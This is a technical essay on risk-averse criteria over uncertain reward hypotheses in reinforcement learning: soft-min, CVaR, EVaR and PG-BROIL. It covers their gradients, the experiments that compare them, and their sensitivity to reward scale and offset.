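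Supporters of expected utility object that a reward function should already measure how bad a disaster is. If −500 is the right number for r_1, and the agent really believes r_1 has a 5% probability, then the mean already accounts for both, and a further penalty counts the disaster twice. This argument is strong when the rewards are trustworthy measures of value, but weaker when nobody has checked the scale of the inferred rewards or the posterior is only a rough approximation.

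A further objection, made by Al-Najjar and Weinstein in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, is that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour over time that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision.

The soft-min can produce both. Take the robot with two jobs again, call them A and B, and let α be 2. Each job is worth 1 under only one of the two equally likely hypotheses, so either job alone has a soft-min of

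−(1/2) log((exp(−2) + 1)/2) ≈ 0.28.

Suppose a fair coin toss determines which job the robot does. The soft-min is 0.5, as it was for an even split of the robot's time. The robot can instead decline and do a task worth 0.4 under both hypotheses. If it must choose before the toss, it accepts. If it sees the result first, it declines whichever way the coin lands, because either job alone has a soft-min of only 0.28. A robot that foresees this would give up some reward to avoid seeing the result before it chooses, even though the toss carries no information about the reward function.

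Past rewards matter in a similar way. If a robot has already done job A and counts the reward it earned under each hypothesis, it prefers to do job B next. Doing A again would give totals of 2 and 0, with a soft-min of 0.34, while switching to B would give 1 under both hypotheses, with a soft-min of 1. An agent that maximises the mean would be indifferent between the two jobs whatever it had done before.

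In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that such behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are in doubt. The objection also depends on when the agent decides. If it chooses a complete policy at the start and keeps to it, extra information cannot lower the best soft-min, because the agent can choose a policy that does not depend on that information. The problem arises when an agent recalculates its policy after each observation without counting the branches that can no longer occur.

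### Why no single reward function gives the same ranking

The two-job example shows that no single reward function, given to an ordinary planner, can reproduce the soft-min's caution. Let R be any reward function, with values R(A) and R(B) for the two jobs. An even mixture has value (R(A) + R(B))/2, which is never more than the larger of R(A) and R(B). So no R can make the mixture strictly better than both jobs, whereas the soft-min gives the mixture 0.5 and each job 0.28. At best, R values the jobs equally, so the mixture only ties with them and a planner may do job A every time.

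Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward function reproduces a criterion's ranking of all policies, then some weighted sum Σ w_i r_i does too. They compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. A single reward function can reproduce the hard minimum's ranking only when the same hypothesis gives every policy its lowest value, so that the other hypotheses never matter.

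They do not cover the log-sum-exp formula, but a short argument shows that a single reward function can replace it only if any two policies with the same soft-min also have the same expected return under every hypothesis. If two policies have the same soft-min but different expected returns under some hypothesis, their lists of returns cannot differ by a constant, because adding a non-zero constant to every return would change the soft-min. The soft-min is strictly concave between lists that do not differ by a constant, so a fair coin toss between the two policies scores strictly higher than either. A single reward function that ranks the two policies equal must rank the toss equal to them too, so it cannot match the soft-min's ranking. The condition for replacement holds, for example, when the hypotheses differ only in scale and so agree on every ranking.

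Skalse and Abate require the reward function to match the whole ranking of policies because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy, so imperfect policies must be ranked correctly too. The requirement is much easier to meet if only the best policy matters. Any deterministic policy that chooses its action from the current state alone is the unique optimum for some reward function, but no randomised policy is. In their example of rock, paper, scissors, no reward function makes playing each move a third of the time the only optimal policy.

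They explain the failure for the hard minimum partly by the need for memory, since the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. But randomisation can replace memory when all hypotheses use the same discount factor, because any history-dependent policy then has a memoryless, randomised counterpart with the same occupancies, and therefore the same v_i.

The soft-min values randomising because it applies the exponential to each v_i, which already averages over the agent's own coin toss. A toss between jobs therefore counts as a certain 0.5. On a single run, however, the robot does only one job, and under the true hypothesis it earns either 1 or 0. If the agent instead applied the exponential to the return of each run, the coin toss would score 0.28, the same as either job. Randomising does diversify over many runs, but its benefit is harder to defend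 when there is only one.

The same feature affects the robot at the doubtful region if it may randomise. When it had to choose between always crossing and always going round, it went round at α = 0.01. With randomising allowed, the best policy crosses about 3.3% of the time, which raises the soft-min from 0 to about +0.09. Under r_1, the formula treats a 3.3% chance of losing 500 as a steady loss of 16.5. However large α is, a small enough share of any gamble with a positive mean raises the soft-min, because the gain is proportional to the share and the penalty is roughly proportional to its square. A designer who wants the robot never to risk the −500 needs a hard constraint or a restriction to deterministic policies.

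Applying the exponential to each run would remove the preference for mixing, but a single reward function still would not be enough in general. Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the original reward is not trivial, no reward function has a return equal to the exponential utility of the original reward's return on every conceivable run. Such a reward function can exist for particular environments, such as one shaped like a tree, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the new reward would no longer produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

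### The reward function that fits afterwards

A weaker claim does hold. Let π* be a policy with the highest soft-min, and let q* be the tilted posterior for its expected returns. Then π* is also optimal for the single reward function

r* = Σ q*_i r_i.

Suppose some policy π′ had a higher expected return under r* than π* does. The agent could then follow π′ with a small probability ε and π* otherwise. To first order, this would change the soft-min by ε times the advantage of π′ under r*, because the q*_i are also the partial derivatives of S with respect to the v_i. The soft-min would rise, which contradicts the choice of π*.

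Bäuerle and Rieder prove the corresponding result for sequential problems by showing that the agent and the adversary can move in either order without changing the value. The cautious agent then behaves like a risk-neutral one with a more pessimistic prior. In their example, a statistician must decide whether the chance of success in a repeated trial is 1/3 or 2/3. She loses 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for each further observation. She initially assigns probability 0.1 to the chance being 1/3. With α = 0.1, her choices match those of a risk-neutral statistician who initially assigns it probability 0.232.

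At that level her behaviour does not change, since she would answer 2/3 immediately at either belief. The tilted belief reaches 13/30 when α is about 0.19. At that point, answering immediately and making one more observation are equally good on average, and at any higher α her best policy randomises between the two.

This contradicts the same theorem's further claim that some deterministic policy is always optimal for the soft-min. Some deterministic policy is optimal for the averaged reward r*, but it may tie under r* with policies that have different soft-min values. In the two-job example, the even mixture has equal returns under both hypotheses, so q* is the original posterior and each job is worth 1/2 under r*. Both jobs and every mixture of them are then optimal for r*. A planner that receives r* may therefore do only job A and get a soft-min of 0.28, although the best possible is 0.5.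 When r* has a unique optimal policy, that policy also maximizes the soft-min, so the planner finds it.

The more serious limitation is that r* depends on what the agent can do. Suppose that, in a second environment, an attempt at job B succeeds only half the time, while the reward hypotheses, their probabilities and α stay the same. Always attempting job B now has an expected return of 0 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other. The best policy attempts job A about 56% of the time and has a soft-min of 0.36. Its expected return is lower under the hypothesis that values job B, so the tilted posterior becomes 1/3 and 2/3. The new r* therefore values finishing job A at 1/3 and finishing job B at 2/3, so an attempt at either is worth 1/3. The r* from the first environment valued the two jobs equally. Under that r*, an attempt at A is worth 1/2 and an attempt at B is worth 1/4, so a planner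 that kept it would always choose A and get a soft-min of only 0.28.

The tilted posterior therefore changes with the environment, so a designer cannot calculate it once and reuse it as a more cautious belief. A lower success rate at job B doubles the odds of the hypothesis that job B is valuable, even though the success rate is no evidence of the job's value. To find r* in a new environment, the designer first has to solve the soft-min problem there.

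## Gradients: the soft-min compared with the hard minimum and CVaR

When an environment has finitely many states and known dynamics, a solver can find the policy with the highest soft-min directly. In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters θ in small steps along the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each parameter. The soft-min has a gradient wherever the v_i do. The hard minimum and CVaR lack one at certain points, which Javed and colleagues give as a reason to consider the entropic measure instead.

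### One set of gradients, different weights

Let ∇v_i be the gradient of the policy's expected return under r_i, and write Z for Σ p_i exp(−α v_i), so that S = −(1/α) log Z. The chain rule gives

∇S = −(1/(αZ)) Σ p_i exp(−α v_i) · (−α ∇v_i) = Σ q_i ∇v_i,

where q_i = p_i exp(−α v_i)/Z is the tilted posterior. A training step on the soft-min is therefore an ordinary step for a single reward function, Σ q_i r_i, except that the weights change after every step as the policy's returns change. Nobody has to know the averaged reward r* in advance, because the weights approach q* as the policy approaches the best one.

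The hard minimum and CVaR average the same gradients with different weights. The hard minimum puts all the weight on the hypothesis with the lowest v_i. Where two hypotheses tie for lowest, it has no gradient, because the rate of change depends on which of them is lowest after the step. CVaR over the worst fraction δ gives weight p_i/δ to each hypothesis below the cutoff. The hypothesis at the cutoff gets the rest of the weight, so that the total is 1, and those above it get none.

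Suppose three equally likely hypotheses value a policy at 10, 8 and 2. The weights are then as follows:

| Criterion | r_1 (v = 10) | r_2 (v = 8) | r_3 (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Soft-min, α = 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.500 |
| Soft-min, α = 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.936 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Hard minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ratio of two soft-min weights is q_i/q_j = (p_i/p_j) exp(−α(v_i − v_j)). With equal probabilities, it changes by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1/α of difference in value. The ratio also determines how small gains and losses trade off. A small gain under r_3 makes up for a loss under r_1 up to 2.2 times as large at α = 0.1, and up to 55 times as large at α = 0.5. Under CVaR or the hard minimum, any gain under r_3 makes up for any loss under r_1, as long as v_1 stays above the cutoff.

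The weights also change differently during training. Suppose v_2 rises from 9.9 to 10.1, overtaking v_1. CVaR over the worst half then abruptly moves a weight of one third from r_2 to r_1, which may sharply change the direction of training. The soft-min weight of r_2 changes by less than 0.004 at either value of α.

CVaR changes less abruptly as the number of samples grows. With 20 equally likely samples and a 5% tail, one hypothesis carries all the weight. With 2,000 samples, 100 hypotheses share the weight, and replacing one with another moves only 1% of it. For a continuous posterior, *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) gives the gradient of CVaR as the average gradient over the tail, provided the cutoff varies smoothly with the policy. For CVaR, the missing gradients are therefore largely a result of using too few samples. Adding samples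 does not fix the hard minimum in the same way, because its gradient always comes from a single sample.

### The cost of smoothness

A gradient that exists everywhere can still change very quickly. Differentiating once more gives the curvature of the soft-min:

∇²S = Σ q_i ∇²v_i − α Cov_q(∇v_i).

The first term averages the curvatures of the v_i. The second comes from the shifting weights, and Cov_q is the covariance matrix of the gradients under the tilted posterior. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) works out the case in which every v_i is linear, as expected returns are in a policy's occupancies. The first term is then zero. Let D be the largest distance between any two of the gradients. Along any direction, the gradients' components lie in an interval of width at most D, so their variance is at most D²/4 and the curvature is at most αD²/4.

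For the robot that splits its time between two jobs, with v_1 = θ and v_2 = 1 − θ, the slope of the soft-min is −tanh(α(θ − 1/2)). The curvature reaches its largest size, α, at the best policy, θ = 1/2. Suppose training starts at θ = 0.45 and each step moves θ by 0.1 times the slope. On the hard minimum, whose slope is always +1 or −1, θ alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 forever. On the soft-min with α = 10, θ moves to 0.496 and then to 0.500. With α = 40, the soft-min bends so sharply that θ again ends up alternating between about 0.45 and 0.55. With this step size, training on the soft-min settles at the best policy only if α is below 20.

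A larger α brings the soft-min closer to the hard minimum but raises the bound on its curvature. With N equally likely hypotheses, the soft-min exceeds the hard minimum by at most log(N)/α. In the three-value example, the soft-min is 6.06 at α = 0.1 and 4.07 at α = 0.5, while the minimum is 2. Setting α = log(N)/ε guarantees an error of at most ε and makes the curvature bound D² log(N)/(4ε). Halving ε therefore doubles this bound. Adding hypotheses has a smaller effect, since going from 20 samples to 2,000 raises log N only from 3.0 to 7.6.

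Nesterov (2005), in *Smooth minimization of non-smooth functions*, turned this trade-off into a faster method. For a general function with corners, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best value grows as 1/ε². Smoothing reduces this to 1/ε when the function is explicitly a maximum or minimum of simpler ones. Ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, explain why this does not contradict the proof that 1/ε² is unavoidable. The proof covers methods that use only the function's values and gradients at chosen points, whereas smoothing uses the function's known structure.

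The gain requires an accelerated method as well as smoothing. Ordinary gradient ascent on a smooth concave function takes a number of steps proportional to the curvature divided by ε. The curvature is itself proportional to 1/ε, so the total is again of order 1/ε². An accelerated method, which carries momentum from one step to the next, takes a number of steps proportional to the square root of that ratio, so its total is of order 1/ε. The guarantee also requires concavity, and the soft-min is concave in a policy's occupancies but generally not in the parameters of a neural network.

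Replacing the log-sum-exp with another smooth formula would not reduce the error much. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, compare all formulas whose weights change no faster than those of the log-sum-exp, meaning that if no v_i changes by more than x, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most αx. The soft-min is never below the minimum. For long lists, they prove that any formula that likewise errs on only one side must allow an error of at least about 0.81 log(N)/α, compared with log(N)/α for the log-sum-exp. If a formula may err on both sides, both figures halve, because shifting the log-sum-exp by a constant splits its error evenly. Slightly better formulas exist for every N. This result depends on measuring a change by the largest shift in any single v_i. If changes are measured by Euclidean distance instead,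 the best possible error stays below a constant for any N, and the log-sum-exp's disadvantage grows with N.

All this applies to a designer who uses the soft-min to approximate the hard minimum. A designer who has instead chosen α to express a degree of caution has no approximation error to reduce, but cannot lower α to make training easier without changing which policy is best.

Lin and colleagues tested whether smoothing helps in practice by training one neural network on several tasks at once, minimizing either the largest weighted loss or a smooth version of it. They measured the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task. On images of indoor scenes, with three tasks, the hard version was 5.7% worse than separate networks and the smooth version was 8.5% better. Averaging the tasks' losses equally gave a gain of only 0.9%. The smooth version lies between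 the hard maximum and the equal average but beat both, so its advantage probably came from easier training as well as from a milder criterion. It also beat both on two other datasets.

They then varied the smoothing on five engineering design problems. The smooth version beat the hard one in 19 of 20 combinations of problem and smoothing level, but no level was best for all five problems. On a rocket injector, the strongest smoothing did worse than no smoothing. Starting with strong smoothing and reducing it during training, as theory suggests, brought no clear improvement.

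The benefit may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where an agent must estimate each v_i from runs that vary by chance. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, analyse the hard and smooth criteria for an agent with several reward functions. The experience required grows as 1/ε² for both, and smoothing improves only the less important terms. Smoothing also helps when the worst weighted shortfall cannot be reduced further. The hard criterion may then rank policies equally even if some are better on the other objectives, whereas the smooth criterion still ranks the better ones higher.

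### PG-BROIL, step by step

BROIL mixes the mean and CVaR with weights λ and 1 − λ. Javed and colleagues extended it to continuous environments with unknown dynamics by following gradients, and called the result PG-BROIL. Their appendix replaces CVaR with the entropic risk measure.

The method relies on a standard formula for the gradient of an expected return:

∇v_i = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · A_i(s_t, a_t) ].

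Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability with which the policy picks action a_t in state s_t. The advantage A_i measures how much better that action is under r_i than the policy's average action in the same state. The expectation is over runs of the current policy, so the same runs serve for every reward hypothesis. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
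2. Score every run under each of the N reward functions, and average the scores to estimate v_1, …, v_N.
3. For CVaR, try each v_i as the cutoff σ in the formula for CVaR and keep the one that gives the highest result. For the entropic version, calculate the tilted posterior q from the v_i.
4. Give each recorded action a single weight W. For CVaR, W = Σ p_i A_i · (λ + (1 − λ)/δ) over the hypotheses with v_i ≤ σ, plus Σ p_i A_i · λ over the rest. For the entropic version, W = Σ [λ p_i + (1 − λ) q_i] A_i.
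5. Adjust θ to make actions with positive W more likely and actions with negative W less likely.

With λ = 1, both versions reduce to ordinary training on the mean reward. Javed and colleagues used PPO for the last step in most of their experiments. PPO is a common algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of an action.

The method computes N − 1 more scores per run than ordinary training but needs no extra runs. Handling uncertainty about dynamics takes more runs. Russel and colleagues, who use the entropic measure as a constraint on a policy rather than as its objective, sample several models of the environment in each episode and generate separate runs from them.

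The CVaR weights in step 4 are not quite right for a short list, because the formula counts a hypothesis in full even when only part of it lies in the tail. For the values 10, 8 and 2, with the worst half as the tail, it gives r_2 and r_3 weights of 2/3 each, which add up to 4/3. The correct weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The entropic version avoids this error because its weights always add up to 1, and a small correction would remove it from the CVaR version.

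*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) warns that policy gradients containing exponentials of value estimates can become numerically unstable. For a finite list of v_i, subtracting the lowest v_i from all of them before taking exponentials fixes this. Every exponential then lies between 0 and 1, and the q_i do not change.

Applying the entropic formula to the randomness between runs, instead of to reward hypotheses, can also interfere with exploration. Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) do this for a single known reward in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, so the exponential weights apply to individual runs. In their one-dimensional example, risk-averse updates always reduced the random variation the agent uses to explore, and Nass et al. warn that training may converge too early as a result. In PG-BROIL, each v_i is already an average over runs, so this variation does not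 count as a risk in itself.

### What the experiments found

The most thorough test was TrashBot, a task in which a robot should collect pieces of trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border around it. Javed and colleagues gave the robot three comparisons between pairs of runs that a person had steered. Each reward hypothesis assigns weights to being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up trash. Time in the white area was correlated with the preference but didn't cause it, so the comparisons left it unclear how much of the reward came from trash.

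They trained ten times and tested over 100 episodes of 100 steps each. With CVaR over the worst 5% and λ = 0.8, the robot collected an average of 8.4 pieces of trash per episode and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area. A robot trained on the mean of the same posterior collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. Under the mean reward, staying in the white area scored about as highly as collecting trash, so that robot had little reason to collect. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised merely being in the white area, so the CVaR robot, which also had to do well under those functions, could not do so by staying there.

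Even a λ of 0.8 changes the weights considerably. If the 20 sampled reward functions start with equal weights, the worst one gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24, and each of the others gets 0.04.

Two details weaken the result. Javed and colleagues chose the best λ of those they tried by how the robot actually performed, which a designer who does not know the true reward could not do. They also give another set of figures for the same amount of training, in which the robot collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey area. The advantage is therefore better supported for collecting trash than for avoiding the border.

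PG-BROIL with CVaR also did well in two tasks, with only three training runs each. A robot arm that had learned from preferences spent 1.7 steps per episode in a region of unknown value, compared with 13.5 when trained on the mean reward. It also spent slightly more time at its target. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while the best of five other methods scored 1.7. These comparisons support hedging against several reward functions, but they do not test the soft-min.

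Training was less reliable with nearly all the weight on CVaR. In the navigation task with regions of uncertain cost, the policy trained at λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Since λ = 0 optimises CVaR alone, its lower CVaR is a failure of training rather than a trade-off with the mean. Javed and colleagues suggest that the sharp cutoff in the CVaR gradient is the likely cause.

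But abrupt switches between hypotheses cannot be the explanation in this task. All five hypotheses penalize distance equally and differ only in the value they assign to being in the grey region. Whenever the robot enters the region, r_1 is the worst hypothesis and fills the whole 4% tail, so optimizing CVaR amounts to ordinary training on r_1 alone, which has no corners where the gradient would jump. The rare and very large penalty may instead have made the gradient estimates noisy.

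Ties at the cutoff could still cause trouble. If no run in a batch enters the region, all five v_i are equal and the CVaR formula counts every hypothesis as part of the tail. The weights then add up to 25 instead of 1, unless the code rescales them. Handling ties correctly would fix this without a soft-min.

The entropic version repeated three of the experiments:

| Task | Entropic version compared with CVaR |
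|---|---|
| CartPole (a cart balancing a pole, with uncertain reward for its position) | Similar trade-off between mean and robustness, and similar stability |
| Navigation past grey regions | Similar overall, but at λ = 0 and 0.2 the robot clipped the edge of a region that it avoided entirely with CVaR |
| TrashBot | Similar results, with the best λ at 0.7 instead of 0.8 |

The clipped edge follows from the formula because, as in the one-shot version of the task, a small enough exposure to the region raises the soft-min at any α. The hard minimum counts the full −500 for every unit of exposure. A designer who wants the robot to stay out of the region altogether would therefore prefer the CVaR policy here, even though its gradient is less well behaved.

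Javed and colleagues found the soft-min and CVaR similarly stable in training, although these three tasks should have favoured the soft-min. CartPole has seven equally likely hypotheses and TrashBot has 20, so a 5% tail contains at most one of them, and in both tasks CVaR is the hard minimum. In CartPole, the most cautious policy also lies at a corner of the hard minimum. The reward is the cart's position times an unknown number between −1 and 0.2, so one hypothesis is worst to the left of the centre and another to the right, and the hard minimum is highest where they switch. If missing gradients were a serious obstacle, the soft-min should have trained noticeably better on these tasks.

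One possible reason is that sampling noise already smooths the corner. Near a tie, the estimated v_i vary from batch to batch, and so does the hypothesis that ranks worst. The gradient direction, averaged over many updates, therefore changes gradually. Small training steps have a similar effect.

The evidence is too limited to rule out an advantage for the soft-min. The entropic experiments used an α of 0.001 for CartPole and 1 for TrashBot, with no attempt to match the caution of the CVaR version, and a small α could hide both the benefits and the costs of smoothness. All three tasks are also small. No later work seems to have compared the two criteria directly over reward hypotheses. The claim that differentiability makes the soft-min easier to train therefore rests on the mathematics and on results from other kinds of problem.

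## Sensitivity to the scale and offset of the sampled rewards

Javed and colleagues used an α of 0.001 for CartPole and 1 for TrashBot, and gave no reason for either value. Because α has units of one over reward, its effect depends on the size of the returns, so we can't compare the two robots' caution from these values alone. A designer choosing α therefore has to know the scale of the rewards. This is manageable when all the reward hypotheses share one scale, but much harder when each has its own scale and zero point, because the evidence about the reward often determines neither.

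### One scale for all the hypotheses

Only the products α·v_i enter the exponentials, so if an engineer multiplies every reward by 10 and leaves α unchanged, the agent ranks policies as if α were ten times as large. At α = 0.0005, crossing the doubtful region has a soft-min of +1.2, so the robot crosses. With rewards ten times as large, the soft-min is −712 and the robot goes around, although neither the region nor the evidence about it has changed.

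The mean, CVaR, the hard minimum and BROIL's mixture of mean and CVaR at any λ avoid this problem. Each becomes ten times as large when the rewards are multiplied by ten, so it leads to the same choice.

A different unit could have reversed the outcome of a published experiment. Russel and colleagues set α to 0.9 unless they note otherwise, and require the soft-min to be at least 1. In one task the agent chooses among three assets. One has a Gaussian return with mean 4 and standard deviation 6, so its soft-min is 4 − 0.45 × 36 = −12.2, far below the requirement. Another never returns less than 1 and has a mean of 3, and the cautious agent learns to pick it. Using a unit ten times as large would divide the returns and the required minimum by ten. The Gaussian asset would then have a soft-min of 0.4 − 0.45 × 0.36 = 0.24, above the new requirement of 0.1. An agent that had to pick a single asset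 would now take the Gaussian one, because it has the highest mean.

Longer tasks have the same effect as larger rewards. Ten crossings are worth ten times as much as one under every hypothesis, because a mistake about the region repeats each time. The robot that accepts one crossing at α = 0.0005 therefore rejects a plan that commits it to ten. Raising the discount factor has the same effect, since a steady reward of 1 per step totals 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

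If the robot can choose how often to cross, the soft-min is highest when α times the expected number of crossings is about 0.00033. At α = 0.0005 that is 0.66 crossings, whether the task offers one opportunity or a hundred. A fixed α therefore works like a limit on total exposure to an uncertain reward. Some designers may want this, but a designer who tunes α on short episodes and then lengthens them may not expect it.

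The scale of the returns also shows how different the two settings of Javed and colleagues were. In TrashBot, the absolute values of the weights in each sampled reward function add up to 1, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If two equally likely hypotheses give the white area weights of +0.1 and −0.1, a robot that stays there for the whole episode has returns of +10 and −10. At α = 1, the soft-min gives the hypothesis with the lower return almost 500 million times the weight of the other, so it is close to the hard minimum in this task. In CartPole, a cart that spends 200 steps one unit from the centre has returns that differ by at most 240 between hypotheses. At α = 0.001, the largest weight is then at most about 1.3 times the smallest, so the soft-min is close to the mean.

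Returns can also change in size while an agent is learning. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, give this as one reason a fixed amount of smoothing is hard to tune in reinforcement learning. Their method adjusts the smoothing during training according to how strongly the objectives' gradients conflict. This suits a designer who smooths only to make training easier, but if α expresses a degree of caution, changing it during training changes which policy the agent is looking for.

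A simple precaution is to report α together with the spread of the returns. The best and worst returns from crossing differ by 550. A robot that must either cross or go round stops crossing when α times this spread exceeds about 0.36, and this threshold is the same in any unit of reward.

### EVaR

Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, removes the dependence on a common scale by choosing α afresh for every policy. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, call the soft-min often impractical because its result depends on scale, and prefer EVaR for that reason. The uncertainty in their work concerns how the environment responds to actions, not the rewards, but the formula is the same. Write S_α for the soft-min at risk aversion α, and let δ be a worst fraction, as in CVaR. Then

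EVaR = max over α > 0 of [ S_α − (1/α) log(1/δ) ].

The subtracted term is large when α is small, and S_α is low when α is large, so an intermediate α is usually best.

To find the effect of multiplying all returns by a positive constant c, recall that the soft-min of the values c·v_i at risk aversion α is c times the original soft-min at risk aversion cα. The bracket becomes

c·S_{cα} − (1/α) log(1/δ) = c · [ S_{cα} − (1/(cα)) log(1/δ) ].

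As α runs through all the positive numbers, so does cα, and the largest value of the bracket on the right is therefore the original EVaR. The new EVaR is c times the original, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

We can also see this by considering the adversary who reweights the hypotheses. Under the soft-min, the adversary incurs a penalty of 1/α in reward for each unit of KL divergence from the posterior. Under EVaR, there is no penalty, but the adversary may only choose probabilities q with KL(q‖p) of at most log(1/δ). This limit does not depend on the units of reward, so rescaling the rewards does not affect which q the adversary may choose.

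For the worst 10%, the budget is log 10, or about 2.3. The adversary uses it to raise the probability of r_1 from 5% to about 88%. The EVaR of crossing is then −440, and the best α is about 0.0094. If the rewards are ten times as large, the EVaR is −4,400 and the best α is a tenth as large.

For Gaussian returns with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the maximisation has a short answer. The bracket is μ − (α/2)σ² − (1/α) log(1/δ), which is highest at α = √(2 log(1/δ))/σ, and this gives

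EVaR = μ − σ √(2 log(1/δ)).

The penalty is now proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance. A soft-min agent at α = 0.001 avoided the 10,000 independent regions even though crossing them all was almost certain to yield a net gain. An EVaR agent crosses them, because EVaR at 10% is about +24,000. The α that the formula selects falls as the task grows, reaching about 0.00018 for 10,000 regions.

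Hau and colleagues also consider EVaR easier to interpret than the soft-min, because its level has the same meaning as the level of CVaR. But at a given level, EVaR is never higher than CVaR and can be much lower. A single crossing beats going round under CVaR when δ exceeds 90%, but under EVaR only when δ exceeds about 99.9%. EVaR also equals the hard minimum whenever δ is no larger than the probability of the worst hypothesis, because the budget then allows the adversary to put all the probability on that hypothesis. With 20 equally likely samples, a 5% tail therefore gives the hard minimum. EVaR is also harder to plan with, because it lacks the consistency over time that step-by-step planning relies on.

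### A separate scale and zero for each hypothesis

EVaR's guarantee assumes that the same factor c applies to every hypothesis, but inferred reward functions rarely share a unit. Preferences between equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. Neither can demonstrations under the Boltzmann model if the agent's actions don't affect the length of the task. The constant then raises Q(s, a) by the same amount for every action, so the predicted action probabilities don't change.

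The data determine scale only slightly better than offset. Under the Boltzmann model, doubling the rewards and halving the coefficient for the expert's reliability gives the same predictions. If the designer fixes the coefficient in advance, the data do carry information about scale, but it reflects how consistently the expert acted rather than how much is at stake.

Suppose a different choice of zero lowers every return under r_i by k. The mean of every policy then falls by p_i·k, so the ranking by the mean doesn't change. In the soft-min, the term p_i exp(−α v_i) grows by a factor of exp(αk), which has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the odds of r_i by that factor. With α = 0.5 and k = 10 the factor is 148, so an arbitrary choice of zero influences the ranking as much as strong evidence for r_i would.

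Suppose two reward hypotheses, r_1 and r_2, are equally likely. Policy A is better than policy B by 5 under r_1, and B is better by 1 under r_2. Lowering all returns under r_2 by 10 changes neither difference.

| | A | B | A, with r_2 lowered | B, with r_2 lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under r_1 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Value under r_2 | 5 | 6 | −5 | −4 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Soft-min, α = 0.5 | 6.13 | 4.76 | −3.62 | −2.65 |
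| Hard minimum | 5 | 4 | −5 | −4 |

Before the shift, every criterion selects A. Afterwards, the mean still selects A, but r_2 has at least 98% of the weight in the tilted posterior, and the soft-min selects B. The hard minimum also switches to B, as do CVaR and EVaR over the worst half, because both equal the hard minimum when there are two equally likely hypotheses.

The mean does, however, depend on the scale of each reward function. If r_2 is multiplied by 10 in the original table, A is worth 9 and 50, B is worth 4 and 60, and the mean now prefers B. The soft-min still prefers A, but r_2 now has almost no influence on that choice because both policies look safe under it. If the values under r_2 had been negative, the same multiplication would have increased its weight.

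The running example does not have this problem because all five hypotheses penalize distance equally, so a reward of 40 means the same under each. Rewards are also comparable when a designer writes down a shared reward with one uncertain term, but usually not when the designer samples whole reward functions from preferences or demonstrations.

### Ways to make hypotheses comparable

Any remedy has to hold some quantity equal across the hypotheses. When each reward function is a weighted sum of a state's features, the easiest quantity to fix is the length of the weight vector. Javed and colleagues do this, normalising the weights by the sum of their absolute values in TrashBot and by Euclidean length in the robot-arm task. This rules out a hypothesis whose weights are all a thousand times as large as another's. It also assumes that the total strength of a person's concerns, summed over whichever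 features the designer listed, is the same under every hypothesis. Measuring one feature in different units changes the result of the normalisation.

Normalising the weights does not remove offsets. While the TrashBot robot stays on the map, it is always in either the white or the grey area, so lowering both of those weights by the same amount is an offset. Suppose one hypothesis has weights of 0.2 for white, −0.2 for grey and 0.6 for trash. Lowering the first two by 0.6 and normalising again gives about −0.22, −0.44 and 0.33. The two reward functions rank all runs of 100 steps identically, but a robot that stays in the white area and picks up five pieces of trash gets 23 under the first and about −21 under the second. If other hypotheses in the sample rank the runs differently, the version with the negative weights is far more likely to outweigh them. The CVaR robot in TrashBot did well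 partly because many sampled reward functions penalised the white area, and some of those may have owed their influence to an offset of this kind.

Range normalisation removes both the scale and the offset. Murillo-González and colleagues subtract the lowest return seen during training for each objective, which cancels any added constant, then divide by the difference between the highest and lowest returns, which cancels any constant factor. Every objective then runs from 0 to 1. Applying this method to reward hypotheses means assuming that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally under each hypothesis.

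That assumption can discard the information that made caution worthwhile. When the robot must either cross the doubtful region or go round it, crossing scores 0 under r_1 and r_2 and 1 under r_4 and r_5. Going round scores the reverse, and the options tie under r_3. A loss of 500 now counts as much as a missed gain of 40, and the robot crosses at every α.

The result also depends on policies that nobody would choose. In the table above, A and B tie after range normalisation because each is best under one hypothesis and worst under the other. If we add a policy C that is worth −91 under r_1 and 5 under r_2, the range under r_1 becomes 100, so B scores 0.95 there instead of 0, and the soft-min clearly prefers B. When the range comes from experience, one disastrous early run can have the same effect.

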